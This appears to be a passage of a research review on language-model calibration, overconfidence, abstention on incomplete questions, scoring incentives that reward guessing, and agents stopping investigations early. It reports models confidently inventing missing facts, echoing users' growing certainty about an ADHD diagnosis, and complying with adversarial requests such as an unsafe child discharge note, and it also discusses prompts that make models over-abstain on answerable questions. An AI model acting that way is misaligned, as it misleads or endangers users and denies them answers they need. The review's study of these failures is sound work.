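Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect in people, and it can arise without any wish to look clever. Confidence that follows accuracy only loosely will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The extreme case was Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model whose overconfidence rose by almost one point for every point of added difficulty, which is roughly what would happen if its confidence didn't change with difficulty. Reasoning models did much better, with an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the real probability, against 0.48 for chat models. These figures may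 not carry over to other subjects, because predicting lifespans is an unusual task and the life tables may have been in the models' training data.

Reasoning models have shown the same weakness elsewhere. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four of them, all released between December 2024 and February 2025, on five established sets of questions. The models were more than 90% accurate on the two easiest sets and less than 40% accurate on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that GPT-4 had each got wrong at least once. As accuracy fell from one set to another, calibration error rose almost in step for three of the models. A model that always gave about 90% confidence would produce the same result, and would look well calibrated on an easy test only because it was usually right. The fourth model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed this pattern less closely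 and was the best calibrated overall.

People are overconfident too, but in the comparison by Sun and colleagues, their confidence matched their accuracy better when they were unsure. Human participants answered 66% of a set of yes-or-no reasoning problems correctly and estimated 70%. When they said they were 50% sure, they were right 54% of the time. The models overestimated their accuracy more as their confidence fell. For GPT-4o and o1, a drop of 10 points in stated confidence went with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy, so an answer given with 80% confidence deserved much less than 80% trust.

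In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues let participants revise their answers after seeing a model's answer. Their accuracy rose by 6 to 7 points, but their confidence rose by more. Also showing them the model's stated confidence did not significantly improve their accuracy further, and it made them even more overconfident.

### Looking again and thinking longer

*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel) describes a Carnegie Mellon University study of whether people and chatbots judge their performance better after a task than before it. Researchers asked people and four chatbots to predict how well they would do on tasks such as trivia and a drawing game similar to Pictionary, and then to estimate how well they had done. Both groups were overconfident beforehand. People who expected 18 right answers and got 15 would typically lower their estimate to about 16 afterwards. The chatbots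 did not lower theirs and, if anything, became more overconfident.

The worst case was Gemini in the drawing game. It predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14. ChatGPT-4 identified an average of 12.5, about as many as the human participants. The researchers collected the data over two years, using new chatbot versions as they appeared, so the problem was not confined to one release. But the chatbots were estimating a total from memory of the conversation, which may be a different ability from judging one answer at a time.

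Mei and colleagues tried a more structured second look, which they call introspection. A model first answers a question and states its confidence. In a new session, the same model receives the question, the earlier reasoning and the answer, and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, but it cannot change the answer. The researchers used three sets of instructions. The model had only to give a confidence figure under the first, to find flaws first under the second, and to find flaws without seeing its original confidence under the strictest.

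In one case, the question was when the painter Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. The first answer was 1961, at 75% confidence. After review, the confidence fell to 20% because the answer rested on rough biographical guesses. The correct year was 1969.

Asking for flaws improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. On one chemistry question, Claude gave a wrong answer at 90% confidence, and all three reviews raised this to 95%. Each review described the mistaken step as chemically sound. A review can catch an answer that the model says is a guess, as in the sculpture example. It is less likely to catch a false belief that the reviewer shares, because rereading the same argument adds no evidence.

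Thinking for longer has mixed effects for a similar reason. When Mei and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini reason for longer, accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, extra reasoning barely improved accuracy, and calibration got worse. Reasoning can't supply a fact, like the Serra date, that the model didn't learn in training. Calibration may also suffer because the model commits to an answer early and then uses further reasoning to defend it.

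Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, compared the effects of longer reasoning and additional evidence. They asked models to predict the confidence labels of 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Scientists had labelled each statement as having low, medium, high or very high confidence, based on the evidence and the agreement among experts. As the researchers raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning allowance from 0 to 384 tokens, its overestimate of the scientists' confidence grew from 6% to 21%. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right label for 49% of the statements without web search and 89% with it.

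Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information matters more than longer reasoning. The jump from 49% to 89% is weaker support for this than it looks, because the climate reports are online with the label printed after each statement, and the model may have found the label rather than evidence for it. The test also measured agreement with the scientists about published statements, not a model's ability to detect errors in its own answers.

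### Newer models and underconfidence

Results for newer models vary more. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions covering mathematics, spatial puzzles, the exact wording of famous books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.19.

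| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 77% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

The best models matched the human volunteer, but one person with a minute per question is weak evidence of how models compare with people. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the honest random guesser, even though they answered correctly far more often. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of the newest models tested and by far the worst calibrated, so newer models are not always better calibrated.

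Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. The best-calibrated models were also underconfident about the unknowable facts. They usually reported 25% confidence, the accuracy expected from pure guessing, but were right more often than that. Perhaps the answer options contained clues, or some colours and objects are more common than others. Either way, the models used some information that their stated confidence didn't reflect.

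Underconfidence has also turned up in forecasting. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, had human experts review 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, describes one on whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in the 2025 New York mayoral election. The agent found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters, which gives 1.34 million. It called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and put the probability at 25%. More than two million people voted.

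The mismatch between the agent's analysis and its forecast suggests that 25% was too low. An estimate just above the threshold, with wide uncertainty on both sides, would support a probability a little over 50%. The outcome alone doesn't show that the forecast was too low, since events with a 25% chance happen one time in four. In two other cases, the agent identified how an event would later come about but gave it only an 8% or 10% chance.

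Schwarz calls such cases rare but gives no rate for them. A search through an agent's worst forecasts is bound to find some that were too low. One of the four examples is really a case of overconfidence. The agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its official value by the end of the year, but the peso lost about 5%. The agent had written seven paragraphs on why the peso would fall and one bullet point on the election result that helped limit the fall.

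If a model is told to be more cautious in general to reduce its overconfidence, it lowers every confidence figure it states, including those that are already too low. Good calibration requires raising confidence as well as lowering it, depending on the evidence.

### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

Ordinary training does little to reward a model for reporting its confidence honestly. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, so guessing is always worthwhile. Training on human ratings may make the problem worse. Michael and colleagues point out that if people prefer answers that sound sure, the model will learn to sound sure.

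Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model reasons about a question, then gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. The training program subtracts the Brier score from the usual point for being right:

reward = y − (c − y)²

A right answer at full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer at full confidence loses 1. A wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward works out as

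p² − (c − p)²

For any given answer, the model's expected score is highest when c equals p, and that score is p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so it doesn't have to give up accuracy to report its confidence honestly.

Not every proper scoring rule has this advantage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the penalty needs an upper limit. Under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. If training used this score instead of the Brier score, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and states 50% confidence would gain 0.5 points on average for accuracy and lose 0.69 for uncertainty, a net loss of 0.19. It could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0. With the Brier score, the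 deliberately wrong answer still scores 0, but the 50% answer scores 0.25 on average.

Damani and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while training with their reward substantially improved it and kept accuracy high. Calibration also improved on types of question that were not in the training. Their method outperformed a separate program trained to assign confidence to finished answers.

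Lucky answers still earn points under this reward, but over many examples a model that can recognise thin evidence will earn more by lowering its confidence accordingly. The training set must include examples with thin evidence, because if every question comes with all the necessary information, the model can earn the full reward without learning what to do when some is missing.

### How good calibration can hide the fault

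A model's stated confidence can match its average accuracy even when it doesn't change with the evidence, as with the model that reported 70% confidence with or without the imaging results. To see whether the four measures would detect this, suppose a model answers 200 questions and states 75% confidence every time. It gets 95% right on the half that come with full information and 55% right on the half that lack something important, so its average accuracy is also 75%.

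| | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 75% | 95% | −20 points |
| Missing information | 75% | 55% | +20 points |
| All questions | 75% | 75% | 0 |

None of the four measures shows the 20 points of overconfidence on the questions with missing information. A second model could also give 75% confidence every time, but on 200 questions where it has a 75% chance of being right on each. Its confidence would be correct on every question, while the first model ignores its evidence, yet both would have a gap of 0, an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.19 and an AUROC of 0.5.

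The first model could lower its Brier score to 0.15 and raise its AUROC to 0.77 by stating 95% confidence when it has full information and 55% when it doesn't. But a tester who sees only the overall scores can't tell that this improvement is possible, because a Brier score of 0.19 could also result from hard questions.

The overall result also depends on the mix of questions. In a deployment where 80% of requests lack important information, the same model's accuracy falls to 63%. Its stated confidence is still 75%, so it is now 12 points overconfident.

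LifeEval provides a real example of such cancelling. OpenAI's o3 stated 54.1% confidence on average and was right 54.2% of the time, but it was overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues varied difficulty more than evidence, but the errors cancel out in the average in the same way.

Sánchez varied access to the evidence itself. Models worked as financial analysts, with tools for searching a collection of invented company documents, and answered 41 questions three times each. In one condition, the collection contained only the documents needed for the answer. In the other, those documents lay among many irrelevant ones. Combining the results Sánchez gives for each band of confidence produces these figures for two models released in 2026:

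| | Documents available | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Only those needed | 91.8% | 89.4% | +2 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | Full collection | 88.2% | 80.5% | +8 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Only those needed | 98.5% | 82.9% | +16 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full collection | 97.7% | 78.9% | +19 points |

Both models became less accurate when the evidence was harder to find, and their confidence fell by less than their accuracy. Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its confidence also better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. With the full collection, its AUROC is about 0.70, against 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol, if answers in the same confidence band are treated as equally confident.

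With about 120 answers in each row, increases of three to five points in the gap could be due to chance. The automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as an unexpected date style, which makes the models look more overconfident than they were. Claude Fable 5 had used up its search allowance in more than half of the runs with the full collection and had to answer anyway. The evidence was also always available to find. A test without it could give a larger gap, or a smaller one if the models notice its absence.

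Even so, this design comes closer to what a test for jumping to conclusions needs. The tester asks the same questions with full evidence and with some of it hidden or removed, and reports the gap between confidence and accuracy and the Brier score separately for each condition. This matters because a model can have a good overall calibration score and still be overconfident when its evidence is thin.

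## Answering when necessary information is missing

Testers can check for jumping to conclusions directly by taking answerable questions, removing information needed to answer them, and counting how often a model answers anyway. For example, a problem might read "Pens cost $3 each. Ana buys four. How much does she pay?" Without the first sentence, the model should respond that the price is missing or request it. If it answers "$8", it has made up a price of $2.

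A model that declined everything would make no mistakes on the incomplete questions. A fair test therefore mixes in complete ones and measures two kinds of error:

false-answer rate = incomplete questions answered ÷ all incomplete questions

over-abstention rate = complete questions declined ÷ all complete questions

A model that always declines to answer scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, while a model that always answers scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. In the tests described here, the model can't look up the missing fact, but it can abstain, ask a clarifying question, or explain how the answer depends on that fact.

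### Medical questions without a correct option

Handler and colleagues, who reported Grok 3's hasty reply about the hand tremor, tested five models between November 2025 and April 2026. They used 990 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is based on US licensing exams, and AfriMed-QA, which draws on more than 60 African medical schools. They removed the correct option from half of the questions, then shuffled all the questions together. The models were not told which questions had been changed, but the instructions allowed them to abstain if no option was appropriate.

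On average, the models still chose an option in about 70% of the questions that had no correct one. When the researchers added a safety prompt telling the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct, the average fell to about 48%. The table shows the percentage of premature answers without and with a safety prompt, on the exam questions and on two sets of open-ended questions.

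| | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 81 → 65 | 78 → 53 | 55 → 48 | 64 → 42 | 75 → 29 |
| AfriMed-QA | 82 → 66 | 74 → 48 | 53 → 45 | 68 → 47 | 73 → 34 |
| Health conversations | 25 → 19 | 45 → 38 | 34 → 28 | 21 → 16 | 24 → 16 |
| Adversarial requests | 59 → 51 | 91 → 82 | 77 → 62 | 74 → 54 | 90 → 76 |

With the safety prompt, accuracy on the intact exam questions fell by an average of one percentage point across the models other than Grok 3. Grok 3 improved most on the questions without a correct option but lost more accuracy than the other models on the intact ones, so some of its improvement came from declining more often in general.

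The health conversations came from HealthBench, for which physicians wrote the scoring criteria. Without the safety prompt, the models answered prematurely in about 30% of 861 conversations, but the rate depended heavily on the type of question. In the 181 conversations that, like the one about the tremor, lacked context and contained no obvious sign of danger, the rate ranged from 73% for GPT-5.4 to 96% for DeepSeek R1. In the 180 that lacked context but might be urgent, it ranged from 5% to 36%. Handler and colleagues suggest that training may teach models to recognise signs of danger better than it teaches them to notice missing information.

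The overall figure also depends on the share of conversations that lacked necessary information. In 250 conversations, the user had supplied enough information, so a direct answer did not count as premature. If none of those 250 were counted as premature, the average rate for the other 611 was about 42%.

The adversarial requests were 191 messages that physicians wrote to push models into unsafe answers. The models gave unsafe answers 78% of the time on average. Even with the safety prompt, every model failed on most of the requests. One message was a request for notes discharging a five-year-old from the emergency department with oral antibiotics. The child had sharp pain in the lower right abdomen for three days, along with fever and other classic signs of appendicitis. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied both with and without the safety prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

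### Missing options and missing evidence

Removing the correct option from an exam question leaves the evidence in place. If a question describes a heavy drinker with an enlarged, irregular liver but does not offer cirrhosis as an option, the model still has the information it needs to make the diagnosis. Choosing hepatitis would be unwarranted, but the error would be failing to reject a poor option rather than stopping before gathering enough information. The model also has some reason to expect a correct option, because exam questions nearly always include one, although instructions that allow it to abstain weaken that reason.

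The models also had enough evidence in the appendicitis case. The symptoms pointed strongly to an emergency, and the models' mistake was to follow an unsafe instruction anyway.

The low-risk health conversations come closest to testing the fault, but the strict scoring rule counted any direct answer without a request for clarification as premature. A list of common causes and advice on when to see a doctor may help someone with a tremor without committing the model to one diagnosis. The baseline prompt also included an instruction to give a "clear, direct" response, which probably discouraged questions. The 73–96% range therefore measures how often the models answered without asking for clarification, and can't be read as a rate of harmful advice.

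Language models also did the grading. The main results for the open-ended questions rely on grades from GPT-5.4, which was one of the models under test and had the lowest rate of premature answers in the health conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, also under test, graded the same replies as a check. Their agreement on which replies were premature was 0.685, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exam results avoid the problem of models grading models, because a program can count which option a model chose.

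A model's score on one kind of test is a poor guide to how it will do on another. Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on both sets of exam questions and best on the adversarial requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the exams but was second worst in the health conversations. Handler and colleagues interpret the results as a general tendency to answer when a model should stop or ask, but these rankings suggest the tendency is less uniform.

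### When the user becomes more certain

People who ask a chatbot about their health often already have a theory, and they may repeat it with growing conviction without adding any evidence. Qin, Bai and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a user's certainty from the effect of evidence in *When conviction outpaces evidence*. They wrote 24 scenarios about adults who wonder whether they have attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and continued each one in two ways.

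One scenario began with someone who puts off boring tasks. In the first version, later messages added clinical facts: the problem was limited to those tasks, the person had no similar pattern in childhood, and they were coping well. In the second version, the user reported a positive online screening test, identified with ADHD content online, grew more certain and finally asked the chatbot to confirm the diagnosis. A positive screening test is a reason for an assessment but weak evidence of the disorder. In primary care, only about 12% to 22% of people who screen positive on one common test have ADHD.

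The researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in July and August 2026 and collected 1,440 replies. Two trained raters judged whether each reply expressed more diagnostic certainty than the information supported. Overall, 9.6% of replies did so when clinical facts accumulated and 22.2% when only the user's conviction grew. The two versions started out level and then drew apart:

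| Share of replies with unsupported certainty | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 | Message 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical facts accumulate | 9.0% | 8.3% | 9.0% | 9.7% | 11.8% |
| Only the user's conviction grows | 9.7% | 13.9% | 20.1% | 29.2% | 38.2% |

As clinical facts accumulated, the chatbots' typical assessment moved towards ADHD when the facts supported it and away when another explanation became more likely. But it also moved towards ADHD when the user merely sounded more certain. The last message asked directly for confirmation, but this cannot explain the whole effect, because a wide gap had already opened by the fourth message.

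Other differences between the versions might explain some of it. By the fifth message, the user in the conviction version had written an average of 106 words and mentioned ADHD an average of six times, compared with 67 words and about one mention in the evidence version. Repeating the name of a disorder might make a model more likely to settle on it, even if the user expressed no certainty.

The raters' labels are also hard to reconcile. For the last message in the conviction version, they marked 55 of 144 replies as showing unsupported certainty, but judged that 120 of the 144 stayed within appropriate bounds when the user pressed for a diagnosis. At least 31 replies therefore received both labels. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size depends on how strict the raters were.

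### Reasoning training and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test. It combines 20 sets of questions, including answerable ones and more than 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. Some of these lack a key detail, such as how much prednisone to give a dog when the vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but the owner has not mentioned the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, have no known answer, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training.

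For mathematics and science, the researchers made matched pairs by keeping one copy of each problem intact and deleting everything before the final question from the other. The second copy is then just a question like "How much does she pay?", so the missing information should be easier to notice than in most real requests.

The main measure, abstention recall, is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. It equals one minus the false-answer rate. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on a set of medical questions with missing context. Average recall barely changed with size across the Llama 3.1 models, which ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths inside a model).

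Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, the main subjects of the reasoning training. The models often invented the missing information. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason at greater length raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

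Two pairs of models from early 2025 are a narrow basis for a claim about reasoning in general, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The study also relied on a language model to judge whether each reply was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

Results from the Tülu 3 model family make the training explanation more plausible. Its developers had released copies from successive stages of training, so Kirichenko and colleagues could measure each stage separately. Abstention on most types of question improved while the model learned from example answers and from human preferences, then declined during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. But abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply in the first stage, when the model learned from example answers. The researchers suspect that those examples included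 few cases of this kind.

Reasoning models often notice that necessary information is missing. When Kirichenko and colleagues showed their grader the chain of thought as well as the final answer, it found many more expressions of uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to say when it isn't.

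In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues looked for this signal inside ten small open models. Just before writing its first word, a model scores every possible opening. The researchers subtracted the highest score for an opening such as "I don't know" from the highest score for any other opening. A positive difference means that the model is about to answer. The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models carried information about what they could not answer. But it was still positive for an average of 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

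The researchers traced the decision to about 5% of the models' internal components. Some of these, mostly in the earlier layers, pushed towards answering. Others acted later and pushed towards abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse the decision. A small program trained on the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12 percentage points more often than the models' own preference did, and it wrongly declined fewer than half as many questions. So at least in small models, some false answers occur because the model fails to use information it already has.

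### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models, like ordinary exams, don't deduct points for wrong answers, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring is a major reason models state falsehoods confidently. Developers rely partly on such scores to choose training methods and decide which models to release. Nine of the ten widely used tests the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

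Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score with 1 point off per error | Score with 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 | −44 |

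Ordinary accuracy scoring ranks a model that guesses above one that abstains, and even a small penalty for wrong answers reverses the order. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

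The researchers also explain why models end up guessing. In the first stage of training, a model learns patterns from text, but some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous. The model can learn the format of a birthday without learning a particular person's date. The researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a model's error rate on such facts after this stage should be at least about the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say it doesn't know these facts, but tests that reward guessing discourage this.

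One proposal is for testers to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. The model can then apply the threshold rule from the beads game. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, it should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining only above 75% confidence.

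*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* includes an experiment on whether this would change which methods developers have reason to adopt. Four models answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table shows the average score per question.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with the safeguard | Score when the prompt states a penalty of 1 | The same with the safeguard |
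|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, but it improves every score when a penalty for errors is stated. Stating the scoring rule also helped without the safeguard, because the models abstained more when the penalty for errors was larger. Grok 4 would have scored only 0.02 under the same penalty without being told the rule. But none of the models adjusted enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher.

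The experiment shows what a scoring rule rewards, but not how much of the guessing in current models came from such rules. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate their effects experimentally. The decline in Tülu 3 during reinforcement learning is closer to direct evidence, though it comes from one model family.

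Users also rarely say how serious a mistake would be. A model that obeys a stated penalty may still misjudge how much a mistake matters when someone asks about a dog's medicine, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are more like ordinary use. Better knowledge alone can't solve the problem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, states that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

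### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) built AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions, to penalise guessing. These questions do have answers, so the test measures what a model does when the knowledge is missing from the model rather than from the question. The firm's "hallucination rate" has an unusual denominator. According to Artificial Analysis, it is

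incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, on the questions it fails to get right. The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate alone does not show how often the model's answers are wrong. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, for a rate of 50%. A second gets 20 right, gets 32 wrong and declines 48, for a rate of 40%. The second model has the lower rate but gives more than three times as many wrong answers.

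When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three of the models were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly. The Decoder reported hallucination rates of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, 81% for GPT-5.1 at high effort and 64% for Grok 4. Google and OpenAI have since released new models, and Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026, so these rates may not hold for current models.

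A high rate indicates overconfidence rather than ignorance. Gemini 3 Pro covered more facts than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash but had the same rate. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% of the questions correctly, but it had one of the lowest rates and ranked first overall until Gemini 3 Pro's release.

Developers also publish their own hallucination rates. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a rate of 4.2% in its launch post for its Astra model, then changed it to 2% later the same day. Such rates can be compared with the AA-Omniscience rates only if they come from similar questions and exclude correct answers in the same way.

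### The cost of declining and asking

A model can easily achieve a low hallucination rate by declining every hard question, so Artificial Analysis also reports accuracy and a combined score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. It notes that the right balance between answering and declining depends on the task. Inventing a fact is never useful, but trying to build a new software feature may be worthwhile even if the attempt fails.

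A prompt that encourages abstention can make a model abstain too often on some questions and still too rarely on others. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a prompt based on the one from AbstentionBench and tested it on several sets of questions with accompanying evidence. On FEVER, which asks whether the evidence supports a claim, the prompt raised the abstention rate from 32% to 84%, but the share of correct responses, including justified abstentions, fell from 63% to 40%. On FaithEval questions for which abstaining was always right, the same prompt raised the abstention rate from 5% to only 39%.

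Whether a prompt is worth using also depends on how many questions are unanswerable. For the four models other than Grok 3, Handler and colleagues' safety prompt prevented about 18 false answers per 100 exam questions without a correct option and lost about one right answer per 100 intact questions. If a false answer is as bad as losing a right one, the prompt helps when more than about one question in 19 is unanswerable. If only one in 100 is unanswerable, the prompt helps only if a false answer is at least five or six times as bad as losing a right one. Half of the test questions were unanswerable, which favours the prompt.

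Models can reduce both kinds of error by getting better at telling the two types of question apart. Nguyen and colleagues' method in *Twin Worlds* replaces the names in a question and its evidence with invented ones, and does this three times. If a passage about Procter & Gamble never names the chief executive, a model may still supply a name from memory, which it can't do for an invented company. The model answers only if at least two of the three new answers match its answer to the original question once the names are changed back. On FEVER, this produced 66% correct responses with a 35% abstention rate.

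Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) limit over-abstention directly in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*. They identified 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine", that reasoning models write more often when a problem is incomplete. Their program records how densely these phrases occur while a model works on complete problems, then sets a threshold that the model should pass on no more than, say, 5% of such problems. If the model passes the threshold on a new problem, the program stops it, and the developer can have it abstain or ask a clarifying question. The 5% limit holds only if users' complete questions resemble the problems used to set the threshold.

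Clarifying questions also take the user's time and delay the answer. As with drawing another bead, asking is worthwhile only if the reply could change what the model says. The dog's weight, unlike its name, could change the answer, since 5 mg per kilogram means 50 mg for a 10-kilogram dog and 150 mg for a 30-kilogram one. Current models show little sign of asking too many questions. In the HealthBench conversations that already contained enough information, the five models asked for clarification or urged further care only 3.5% of the time on average, with or without the safety prompt.

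A model can often help right away without guessing. It can tell the dog's owner to multiply the dog's weight in kilograms by five, and ask for the weight if the owner wants a figure. AbstentionBench counts a partial answer as an abstention if it points out what is missing, so a model can pass the test without refusing to help. The same reply would fail a test that accepts only "I don't know".

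## Stopping an investigation too early

An agent that can search for evidence has to decide when to stop, whereas a model given an incomplete question can't get more evidence. Stopping is a mistake if another search would have been worth the effort, as drawing one more bead can be in the beads task.

An agent can also go wrong without stopping early, by looking at unhelpful evidence or misjudging what it has found. Choosing evidence and judging it are different skills, and a model can be good at one but poor at the other.

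### Choosing evidence and judging it

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measured the two skills separately with a game. The game has four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player makes between 2 and 15 presses and then names the button that favours red. The presses earn nothing, and the game may hide some of the buttons on each round.

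Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the right one. A red result multiplies the odds that the pressed button is the right one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a green result multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. One red result therefore raises the button's chance from 25% to 37.5%, while one green result lowers it from 25% to about 6%.

Guiomar and colleagues calculated that the best strategy is always to press the available button most likely to be the right one, and to name the most likely button at the end. An ideal player wins 67.8% of games on average. The researchers split any shortfall into two parts:

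sampling loss = ideal player's success rate − success rate of an ideal judge who sees only the results this player collected

inference loss = that ideal judge's success rate − this player's actual success rate

Forty-six people played 100 games each and won about 61%. The table compares their losses, in percentage points, with those of reasoning models at low and high effort.

| | Sampling loss | Inference loss |
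|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 7.3 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low effort | 7.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high effort | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Average of eight models, low effort | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Average of eight models, high effort | 5.1 | 2.9 |

With more reasoning, most of the models judged the evidence better than people did, but they were still worse at choosing it. Every model had a higher sampling loss than the human players, and the difference could be due to chance only for Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort.

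In one game, more reasoning led to a better judgement. Button C had come up red five times out of seven and button A three times out of four. At low effort, the small open model gpt-oss-20b noted only that C had been red twice, and chose C. At high effort, it listed all 15 results, counted them and correctly chose A. By Bayes' rule, A had a 44% chance of being the right button and C 29%, because the right button should nearly always show red and each green result is therefore strong evidence against a button.

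Too little reasoning doesn't seem to explain the weaker sampling, since gpt-oss-20b wrote more reasoning before each press than before its final answer. The game fixes the number of presses, so it tests where a model samples but can't show whether it would stop too soon. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Some newer models also judge evidence better when they reason. *Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) showed seven open models a sequence of letters, one per message, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. Without reasoning, the models did little better than chance and relied mostly on the last few letters. With reasoning, they went back and counted, giving every letter nearly equal weight.

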